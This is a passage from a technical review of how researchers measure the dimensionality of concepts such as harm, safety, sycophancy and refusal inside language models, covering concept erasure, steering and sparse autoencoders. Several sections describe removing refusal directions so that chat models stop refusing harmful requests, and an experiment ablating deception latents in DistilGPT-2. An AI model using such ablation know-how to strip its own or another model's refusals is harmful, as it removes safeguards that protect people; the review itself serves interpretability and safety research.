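RLACE can always erase a yes/no label, such as correct/incorrect, by removing one direction. *The Confidence Manifold* takes the drop to chance under RLACE as confirmation that detecting correctness depends on a low-dimensional subspace, but the drop would happen even if it didn't. In the same models, correctness would have a dimension of one by RLACE and more than 32 by INLP, and neither number describes how the models represent it.

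### Nonlinear probes

The limit of k − 1 applies only to linear probes. After 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on what was left, and it predicted gender with 85% accuracy. After Mean Projection, a similar network reached 82%.

In the harm example, hiding the yes/no label from every possible probe requires removing all three coordinates. If v alone remained, a probe could still read the label from it, because v would be zero for all harmless texts and nonzero for nearly all harmful ones. The label's erasure rank is therefore one against linear probes and three against nonlinear ones, and here the second number is the informative one. A researcher might hope to estimate it from real activations too.

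That is difficult because the class of possible probes is so large. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) defines the goal as statistical independence, meaning that no function of the edited activation should correlate with any function of the label. Some earlier methods compute many nonlinear functions of the activation and then linearly erase the label from them. Akbari and colleagues point out that a probe can still recover the label by combining these functions nonlinearly.

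#### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) comes closest to counting directions. Its method tries to make the classes' entire distributions equal, not just their means as LEACE does. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, and the projection onto them is trained to make the classes as hard to tell apart as possible, as measured by a distance that is zero only if the distributions coincide. The stronger version applies LEACE first.

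They tested it on gender in biographies, using 768-dimensional BERT vectors. A neural network tried to recover gender, and another predicted the person's profession, as a check on what else the projection had destroyed:

| Dimensions kept | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 0 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 618 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 718 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
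| Guessing | | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Gender became steadily harder to recover as Saillenfest and Lemberger removed more dimensions, with no number at which it suddenly disappeared. They say that no number is best for every purpose, and suggest choosing one by limiting how well a probe may recover gender. If the limit were 56%, removing 618 dimensions would be enough, while a stricter limit would require removing more.

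Most of what the projection removed also carried other information, as the fall in profession accuracy shows, so we can't conclude that gender has 618 dimensions in BERT. Some of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable, because many professions in the data are mostly male or mostly female. The method also removes whole directions from every activation, even directions that indicate gender in only some biographies.

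### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, avoid that restriction by moving each activation separately. They assume that the activations from ordinary text lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and that edits along this curved surface do less damage than edits that leave it. Their full method has three stages:

1. LEACE removes the difference in means, which is one direction for a yes/no label.
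2. A second projection removes the two directions along which the variance of the classes differs most.
3. A loop trains a small neural network to detect the concept and asks, for each activation, which way to move it to affect the network's output. It keeps only the part of that move that runs along the surface, which it estimates from the activation's nearest neighbours, and takes a short step.

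The loop runs for up to 60 rounds, and each step covers at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. The first two stages remove at most three directions. The third has no rank, because it can move each activation in a different direction.

The first two stages would completely erase the invented harm concept. LEACE removes h, and the second stage removes u and v because harmful texts vary along them and harmless ones don't. If the kinds of harm lay on a sphere instead of a circle, one coordinate would remain after both stages.

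Avitan and colleagues tested three concepts in the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For safety, the label was whether a response was safe. For sycophancy they used a published set of questions that test whether a model tells people what they want to hear, and for gender the biographies again. After each stage, they trained a new neural network to recover the concept. The table gives its average accuracy:

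| Concept | Guessing | After LEACE | After three directions | After the full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |

Erasing three directions was nearly enough for sycophancy. LEACE alone left 13 percentage points, which were removed only by also erasing the two variance directions, although Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear erasure. For safety, the averages cover widely different results across models. Erasing three directions reduced the network to guessing in four models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, but it was still more than 80% accurate in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Removing more variance directions generally didn't help and began to harm other concepts.

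This is better evidence about dimension than a LEACE rank, which a yes/no label fixes in advance. It suggests that the information about safety in this dataset is simple in some models and spread out or curved in others. Avitan and colleagues also found that the direction for sycophancy changes considerably from one neighbourhood of activations to another, which they take as a sign of curvature. That seems at odds with the finding that three fixed directions remove almost all the information about sycophancy.

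#### Damage to other concepts

For each concept, Avitan and colleagues chose a control that the edit should leave readable: profession for gender, a preference between answers for sycophancy, and which of two responses is more helpful for safety. With the full method, average accuracy on the control fell by 1.4 percentage points for gender and 0.4 for sycophancy, and didn't change for safety. When they let the edits go in any direction instead of restricting them to the surface, accuracy on the concepts stayed 6 to 10 points above guessing, and many edits exceeded the preset limits on damage.

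There is some reason to doubt the safety figure. In most of the 13 models, accuracy on helpfulness changed by less than a tenth of a point, even though the edit had erased a related judgement about the same responses. The helpfulness probe may have been barely better than guessing before the edit, which would have left little accuracy to lose.

The leakage figures are probably optimistic as well. Avitan and colleagues ran up to 60 rounds and picked the one with the least leakage on the test set. The network that measured leakage was also smaller than the one that guided the edits (128 hidden units versus 512) and trained for fewer steps (200 versus 800), so a stronger network might detect leakage that this one missed.

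Strongly related concepts were much harder to protect. In a parallel experiment on photographs of faces, the controls for "male" included wearing lipstick and having no beard. With the five most closely related attributes as controls, the method kept the damage within one point for only 19 of 40 attributes. Harm, cruelty and illegality are presumably also strongly related, so erasing one could easily damage the others.

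### Erasing a concept in a running model

All these tests apply a probe to edited activations. If the model continues running from them, the damage can be much larger, and the number of removed directions doesn't predict it. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how many bits per byte the model needed to predict text. LEACE raised this from 0.69 to 1.73. An older method that removes equally many directions, but doesn't allow for correlations between them, raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left it at 0.69.

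Avitan and colleagues mention toxicity as a candidate for erasure, but they didn't test it. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports removing a "toxic subspace" from four language models. Removing random subspaces had little effect on toxicity, so the choice of directions mattered. The choice of layer mattered too. In Mistral 7B, removing the toxic subspace from the second layer onwards gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 231.7, which makes the model close to useless. Starting one layer later gave a perplexity of 9.7, even though the subspace had the same dimension.

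#### Deception in DistilGPT-2

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tested whether deception returns after being removed from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters. Kapelko used GPT-4 to write 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements, trained sparse autoencoders on two of the model's layers, and scored each latent for deception. In each cycle, Kapelko disabled up to 50 of the highest-scoring latents and then trained the model for five more passes on the deceptive statements alone.

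Over ten cycles, the score fell sharply each time Kapelko disabled the latents and recovered each time the model trained again, often rising above its earlier level. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the model and entangled with its general language ability.

The experiment doesn't establish this. The second half of every cycle teaches the model to produce deceptive statements, so we would expect deception to recover even if the first half had removed it completely. Kapelko found that most of the rise in perplexity happened during this retraining. Five passes over a narrow set of statements could cause much of that rise without any erasure, and a run that skipped the erasure would show how much.

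The score is also a poor measure of deception. It divides a latent's highest activity on deceptive statements by its average activity on truthful ones. A latent that fires at strength 1 on 1% of tokens in both sets scores 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, although it has nothing to do with deception. A latent that fires at strength 1 on half of the deceptive tokens and a tenth of the truthful ones scores only 10. The ranking therefore favours latents that rarely fire, and Kapelko may have disabled a fairly arbitrary selection of them. Kapelko acknowledges that a control with random latents would strengthen the evidence, and that the model is small and the definition of deception narrow.

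A more informative version would count false statements in the model's answers instead of relying on latents. It would also compare how much retraining the model needs to start lying again after losing 50 deception latents, 50 random latents, or none. If the amount were the same in all three cases, removing the deception latents would have made no difference to how easily the model relearns deception.

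## Estimating dimension from interventions on behaviour

Erasure tests measure what a probe can read from the activations, whether or not the model uses that information. Intervention dimension instead counts the independent directions along which shifting the activations changes the model's behaviour.

Researchers count dimensions in two ways. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, look for the smallest set of directions that gives full control of a behaviour. Others look for the largest set of independent directions that each work alone. In the same model, one direction may be enough for full control even though thousands would each work alone.

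Most of this research is about refusal, because refusals are fairly easy to identify. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce refusals, and removing it tests whether refusals depend on it.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some fixed formatting after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused or complied.

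Shifting the models' activations along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Shifting activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

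This test has a weakness. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. In reply, one of the researchers suggested that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words associated with refusing. If "No" is one of those words, steering along it could keep the answer at "No" even if the model's judgement had changed. The result for the harm direction doesn't have this problem, but it may not hold for every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reversed 33% of such replies in Qwen2.5 14B, but an apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a better-controlled test.

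*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports separate directions for harm and refusal in a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied refusing had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer.

The number of directions that control refusal is therefore not the number of dimensions in the model's concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. The separation between harm and refusal may help explain why removing 55 harm directions from Llama barely changed how often it responded safely.

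### From one direction to a cone

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that removing one difference-in-means direction largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wang and colleagues got a similar result in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, where one direction gave nearly full control over safety refusals and adding up to four more barely helped. Directions derived in different ways worked about equally well, so the one Arditi and colleagues used isn't unique.

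Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It starts from N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N and contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, this is everything between two arrows at right angles. In three, it is like the corner of a room, with the arrows running along the edges. Negative weights are excluded because pushing backwards along a refusal direction should make refusal less likely.

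Every direction in the cone has to control refusal. Adding more of the direction should make refusals more likely, and removing it should stop them without changing the model's responses to harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by sampling 256 directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

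The figure of five depends on how weak an effect can be and still count. As the number of dimensions rose, the least effective directions in the cones became much weaker, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the advantage of adding dimensions levelled off at four. Wollschläger and colleagues also can't rule out regions that their search missed.

### Many working directions for one mechanism

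Suppose that, in the invented harm example, the model refuses whenever h, the coordinate for harmfulness, is above some cut-off. Moving a harmless text's representation far enough along (1, 0, 0) makes the model refuse. Moving it only along u or v, the coordinates for the kind of harm, has no effect on refusal. One direction is enough to control refusal, although the concept of harm spans three dimensions.

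Pushing along (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1) also raises h, and these two directions and (1, 0, 0) are linearly independent. Three perpendicular unit vectors can each have an h coordinate of 1/√3, or about 0.58, and every direction in the cone between them raises h. The example therefore has a three-dimensional refusal cone, although the decision to refuse depends on a single number.

The same construction works with any number of dimensions N, if the other coordinates don't affect refusal. The directions at the edges of the cone raise h by 1/√N per unit of push, and the one in the middle raises it by 1. Removing a direction is less effective. If the other coordinates average zero across harmful texts, removing an edge direction lowers the average h by only 1/N:

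| Dimensions of the cone | Rise in h from adding an edge direction | Fall in average h from removing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.02% |

So a model with 4,096 entries per activation could have 4,096 perpendicular directions that all promote refusal through one mechanism. The table also shows why the weakest directions in a cone would become less effective as the cone gains dimensions, which also happened in the real models.

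Removal is the more informative test because its results are harder to account for with this explanation. Removing a single direction from a five-dimensional cone can stop refusals, even though it should take away only a fifth of h at the edges. That might be enough if harmful requests are usually only just above the cut-off, or if removals at several layers add up. Otherwise, the model probably has more than one mechanism.

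Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. For a small push v, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to each entry of the activation. If J gives zero for some direction v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output. Researchers who see only this effect can't tell which of the two the model uses.

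The argument requires directions that J maps to zero, at least approximately. These aren't guaranteed to exist, because a language model usually has far more possible output tokens than entries in its activations. J also differs between prompts, so a direction that doesn't affect the output for one prompt could affect it for another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and truthfulness, and trait scores changed by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But they compared the original and altered vectors with each other, so two vectors that both had no effect would also count as equivalent. In one case, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 counted as equivalent, which is more plausible if neither had much effect.

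### Perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions are perpendicular, removing one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can still make one depend on the other. For example, if a later layer adds the activation's component along v to its component along a perpendicular direction r, removing v before that layer also lowers the component along r after it.

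Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction between two perpendicular refusal directions. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction must not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer.

They found several directions that nearly met this condition. Each tended to be less effective than those before it, but all were more effective than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which they take as evidence of distinct refusal mechanisms.

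A single mechanism could produce the same result. Suppose a model computes a refusal score by adding the activation's components along two perpendicular directions, p and q, and no layer mixes them. Removing p doesn't affect q, so the directions are representationally independent. Removing both lowers the score more than removing one, even though the model computes only one refusal score.

Different effects would be better evidence of separate mechanisms. If p affected only refusals of violent requests and q only refusals of fraudulent ones, a single sum couldn't explain the difference. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions for the same target responses, and they acknowledge that this may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

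### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) looked for such differences by deriving a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as refusals of requests for hate speech or help with crimes, while others were unrelated to harm, such as refusals of incomplete questions or questions that treated the model as a person with a body.

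In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and crime, but 0.40 between those for crime and incomplete requests. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because re-estimating a direction from other prompts of the same kind gave a similarity of about 0.98. Most of the directions were also estimated using the same pool of harmless prompts, which tends to inflate their similarity.

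The average similarity over all 55 pairs is 0.55. The published similarities imply that the first component of the 11 directions, computed without centring, holds between 59% and 74% of the total, so the effective rank at a 90% threshold is at least two.

Pushing along these directions had much the same effect, however. As the push got stronger, the models refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused, with the strength of the push in the units Joad and colleagues used:

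| Direction derived from | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete requests | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Treating the model as a person | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Hate speech | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The directions differed in how strongly they had to be applied. But at strength 60, the direction for treating the model as a person led Gemma to refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones, almost the same as the 98% and 65% for the hate speech direction at strength 30. This match supports Joad and colleagues' description of a single control knob better than the results at full strength do, because at full strength every direction makes the model refuse nearly everything.

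Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that, without any push, the model wrongly refused half of the harmless ones and answered half of the harmful ones. Figures below 50% may partly reflect this selection, since almost any disturbance could change borderline decisions. Pushing Qwen 7B along the direction for incomplete requests was an exception to the pattern, as it left refusals of harmful prompts at 50%.

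Removing a direction revealed a difference between types of refusal that adding one had not. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, the model stopped refusing requests for hate speech and help with crimes, but it still refused 34–45% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than the removed direction.

The directions also affected the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. With the direction for treating the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% said the request was unclear, and with the one for hate speech, 72% cited safety or ethics. These figures come from 25 prompts per direction, and the pattern was less clear in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma, at least, one direction is enough to control whether the model refuses, but controlling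 its stated reason takes more than one.

#### A shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues then looked for the latents behind these directions, using public dictionaries of 16,384 latents for three layers of Gemma. For each kind of refusal, they ranked latents by how much more often each fired on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered, and kept the top 1,000. At each layer, between 878 and 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists. Others appeared in only one list, including 51 to 73 per layer for requests that the model can't carry out, such as transcribing audio.

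The size of the shared core may be misleading. Most of the lists used the same harmless prompts, so a latent that rarely fired on those prompts was more likely to make nearly every list. Joad and colleagues also used only the token just before the response, where few latents would be active. If fewer than 1,000 latents fired more often on the refused prompts, the rest of each list could consist of ties, which a computer might order the same way every time.

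The descriptions of the shared latents also varied with the example prompts. When an automatic labelling system was given prompts from all the datasets, it described latent 550 as responding to requests for harmful public messages. When it was given only requests beyond the model's abilities, it described the same latent as detecting unsupported formats.

Joad and colleagues also averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked latents for each kind and steered along the average. This again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. As with the steering of moral foundations, the result doesn't show how many of the ten latents could change behaviour independently.

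### Different behaviours give different counts

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, such as questions about invented people. The comparison used 213 sets of matched prompts and six models. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

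Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths are √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2), where c is the cosine between the two directions, so they aren't further evidence of a shared mechanism. The words each part favours are more informative. In the last layer, the shared part favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates legal and privacy terms from words about what information is available. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

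Wang and colleagues also studied refusals produced by instructing the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even with five directions, they could not control these refusals reliably. They conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry, but the directions may have been poor. They derived these directions from the last token of completed responses, whereas the safety directions came from prompts. The directions may therefore represent having just written a refusal rather than deciding to refuse. In Qwen, removing several of them also made the text incoherent.

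The clearest comparison of two behaviours in one model comes from Reblitz-Richardson. The experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests that led the model OLMo-3 7B to opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activation from one request into the other, restricted to between 1 and 16 directions that represent moral content. The table gives the effect as a share of the effect of copying without that restriction:

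| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

As Reblitz-Richardson copied more directions, the effect on moral judgement kept growing, while the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. A single harm direction had an effect of 33% on refusal. A researcher who measured only refusal could therefore conclude that the model uses very little of its moral representation, even though it uses much more when making moral judgements.

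The evidence for this difference is limited. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effects as movement along internal directions for refusal and judgement, not as changes in the model's written responses. With only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between the two behaviours includes zero.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions had an effect of 85% on refusal and 79% on judgement, while a single harm direction had an effect of 59% on refusal. Yet Wang and colleagues could control safety refusals in the same model with one direction. Refusal in Llama may therefore depend on many moral directions, even though a push along one direction is enough to change whether the model refuses.

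## Whether a concept has one true dimension

The methods disagree even about the invented harm concept, although its three coordinates are in plain view. Depending on the method and its settings, the concept has anywhere from 1 to 4,096 dimensions:

| Method | Result | What changes the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means or two-way probe | 1 | Nothing, since both always return one direction |
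| Intrinsic dimension of the harmful texts | 1 | Varying severity raises it to 2 |
| Span dimension | 3 | Leaving out harmless texts lowers it to 2 |
| Effective rank at 95%, one direction per kind | 3 | Centring lowers it to 2 |
| Erasure rank, linear probes | 1 or 3 | Yes/no labels give 1, eight kinds plus harmless give 3 |
| Erasure rank, nonlinear probes | 3 | A weaker class of probe can lower it |
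| Fewest directions that control refusal | 1 | A behaviour that also depends on the kind of harm can raise it |
| Most independent directions that each cause refusal | 3 | Unrelated coordinates raise it, up to 4,096 |
| Latent count | 1 to 315 | Dictionary size, permitted error and number of active latents |

Three is the best candidate for the true number, because most of the methods can produce it if the labels are detailed enough and enough latents are allowed to be active. But they agree only because nothing except harm varies in the example and the directions contain no noise. In a real model, each additional direction would account for a little more of the variation among harmful texts, so the researcher would have to decide when to stop counting.

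A concept's "true dimension" could mean the number of dimensions in which its activations vary, or the number that the model uses for a particular behaviour. In the example model, the activations vary in three dimensions, but refusals depend on h alone, so the model would refuse the same requests without u and v. If it also used u and v to explain what kind of harm it objected to, it would be using all three.

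Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, suggest treating interpretability methods as statistical estimators and testing their results against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Probes and sparse autoencoders can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The effective rank of the six moral foundations has this problem, since it was already five before training. Méloux and colleagues also stress identifiability, which means that enough data would single out one answer. A latent count for the circle of harms is not identifiable in this sense, because either 3 or 32 latents can reconstruct the circle to within 10%.

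Counting latents also requires a rule for when two of them are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that similarity of direction and similarity of activity can disagree completely. Two latents can share a direction and never fire together, or be perpendicular and always fire together. In the ring of 32 latents that also write h, neighbours look like near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, and each latent makes the model refuse in exactly the same way. But if only one fires at a time, their similarity in activity is zero. Their causal similarity is also zero, because that measure compares the effects of two latents on the same texts.

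### The finest latents as the real features

According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken and co-workers at Anthropic conjectured in 2023 that a large enough dictionary might recover a model's "true features". On this view, small dictionaries combine features that the model represents separately. In one example from Bricken and co-workers, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger dictionary into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

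The argument for this view is that an autoencoder receives only the model's activations, so it could not separate letters from digits unless their activations differed. If a large dictionary has different latents for blackmail and fraud, the model must represent the two differently in some way.

However, different activations don't have to represent different features. Two points on the circle of harms have different activations, and a dictionary with one active latent per text can keep dividing the arc between them among more latents. A finer set of latents can always reduce the error further, so there is no finest set.

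The number of latents would also depend on the text, because in Michaud and colleagues' model of training, common features get more latents. Suppose a model represents kinds of harm on one circle and kinds of weather on another, identical circle, and that each has a fixed strength and one active latent. With n latents on a circle, the average squared error is roughly proportional to 1/n². For a fixed total number of latents, the total error, weighted by frequency, is smallest when n is proportional to the cube root of the feature's frequency. If people write about weather eight times as often as about harm, weather gets twice as many latents, although the model represents both in the same way.

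### Combinations of fewer atomic features

Leask and colleagues credit several researchers, including Wattenberg and Viégas, with predicting the opposite, that sparsity training would combine simpler features into fine latents. In the full version of their "blue square" example, a model has six features: three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two to represent each coloured shape, while a dictionary with nine can have a latent for each combination and use only that one.

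Peng and colleagues make the most developed case for atomic features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and prove that the list is unique under certain conditions. Under those conditions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active latents, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K. They also prove that larger dictionaries should approximately recover more of the list, starting with the most common features.

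They illustrate the pressure towards atomic features with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. With a very limited vocabulary, this person might invent one word for the pair. But describing a tree on its own would then require that word plus another meaning "no pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would be more useful.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover the coloured shapes, however. It requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that vary freely enough. If blue and square are always at full strength, every blue square has the same activation, and a single latent can reconstruct it exactly. The dictionary of nine then uses fewer active latents than the supposedly unique one. The theorem also doesn't cover harm and blackmail, because blackmail never occurs without harm. These exceptions are important because splitting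 and absorption are easiest to demonstrate with on/off features and hierarchies.

A further theorem extends the recovery result to hierarchies and predicts that a parent latent lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. This seems to conflict with Dorrell's proof that, in an optimal dictionary, separate harm and blackmail latents can't both be active on blackmail unless they share a direction. The results probably differ because the training objectives differ. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents but apply no penalty within that limit. Switching the harm latent off therefore doesn't reduce any penalty, so training is less likely to remove it.

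The experiments mostly support Peng and colleagues. Besides the persistence across sizes described earlier, they found that dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. Principal components from the same collections usually had no overlap, and never more than 15%. For hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, the two largest dictionary sizes gave the best recovery at every level. These tests used embedding models and didn't include value concepts, so they don't establish that a language model has an atomic feature for harm.

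The theory also depends on choosing K well, and nobody knows the right value for a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that if K is too low, even a dictionary with one latent for each feature will tend to mix them. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular, both are present at strength 1, and K allows only one active latent. If the latent for A fires, the reconstruction misses B and the squared error is 1. Tilting that latent by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) towards B lowers the error to 0.80. On texts with only A, the same tilt raises the error from 0 to 0.01. For small enough tilts, the gain always outweighs the loss, so training moves away from the correct features.

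### No canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken into smaller parts. They used stitching to show that their smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and meta-SAEs to break many latents of a larger dictionary into parts. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest that researchers try autoencoders of several sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

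A monitor that only has to flag dangerous requests could use a small dictionary with one broad harm latent, while an investigation into which kinds of harm a model confuses would need a larger dictionary. Choosing the dictionary size to suit the task is sensible, but it means that the number of harm latents partly reflects the researchers' choice, so it can't support a claim that the model's concept of harm is simple or complicated.

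The evidence also describes dictionaries, so a model could have definite units that current autoencoders fail to recover. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, some features persisted in every larger dictionary, which suggests that some units don't depend on the dictionary size a researcher picks.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have become less committed to finding a complete set of units. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how they produce behaviour. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now prefers work that can help with safety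 within 6 to 18 months. These judgements about research priorities show how far researchers are from an agreed list of units, but they aren't evidence that models lack natural ones.

### Subspaces and manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues want to replace individual directions with geometric objects as the basic units of interpretability. This could explain why retrained dictionaries have different latents, since many different sets of latents can cover the same curve. It could also explain why steering with one latent often works badly, since a latent that covers a small part of a curve pushes activations off the curve instead of along it. When they moved activations between the average positions for Wednesday and Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

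They also tested autoencoders on synthetic data made from known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. With a dictionary of 512 latents, small groups of latents captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active. With fewer, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups, and with more, redundant latents diluted them. The manifolds stayed the same, so the variation came from the autoencoder. This fits Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem that splitting stops being necessary once the number of active latents reaches the feature's dimension.

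Treating manifolds as the units still doesn't give each concept a single dimensionality, since the circle has one intrinsic dimension but spans a two-dimensional space. It is also unclear how many units the harm example contains, because it is one feature by Michaud and colleagues' definition but two by Engels and colleagues' test, which separates h from the circle.

A rival proposal uses the network's own neurons as the units instead of an autoencoder's features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, describes image networks trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small network, one neuron covers many kinds of car, and in larger networks it splits into neurons for specific cars. If harm splits in the same way, a larger language model may really represent it in more parts, and no single number of dimensions would hold for all models.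 Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B have one main function, but notes that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing".

### Whether the count levels off

*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, published in December 2025, uses a toy experiment to test whether feature counts keep rising with dictionary size. It introduces the experiment by comparing this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases with a shorter ruler because the ruler follows more of the small bays. The networks had 64 hidden neurons and had to learn three tasks, each of which was to determine whether an even or odd number of four particular bits were on.

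The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 latents, or from half to 16 times the number of hidden neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, the count levelled off as the dictionaries grew, which the paper takes as a sign that the count reflects the network's own structure. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept rising at every size, and a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

The experiment counts "effective features", which give more weight to active latents than to rare ones. If pᵢ is latent i's share of all activity, the number of effective features is

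F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 10 for ten equally active latents. Splitting a latent that accounts for a share p of the activity into m equally active parts multiplies F by mᵖ. Splitting every latent in two would double F, so the measure can detect widespread splitting. But if a concept accounts for 1% of the activity and its latent splits into 32, F rises by only 3.5%. At a share of 0.1%, which seems higher than blackmail's share is likely to be, F rises by 0.35%. F could therefore appear to level off while the latents for one value concept kept splitting.

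Language models also lack most of what made the toy experiment informative:

- The toy task puts a limit on the number of meaningful features. In a language model, nobody knows the limit, so a rising count could come from splitting or from rare concepts that smaller dictionaries had missed.
- A thousand latents were plenty for three small tasks. Even the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for many London boroughs.
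- The known limit helps to show which penalties are adequate. A researcher who chose a language model's penalty because it made the count level off could not then cite the levelling off as evidence of a true number.

The paper warns that absolute counts vary with the autoencoder and recommends comparing networks under identical settings. Such comparisons could show that one model has more effective features than another, but not how many features a model has for harm.

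### Moral pluralism and harm-based monism

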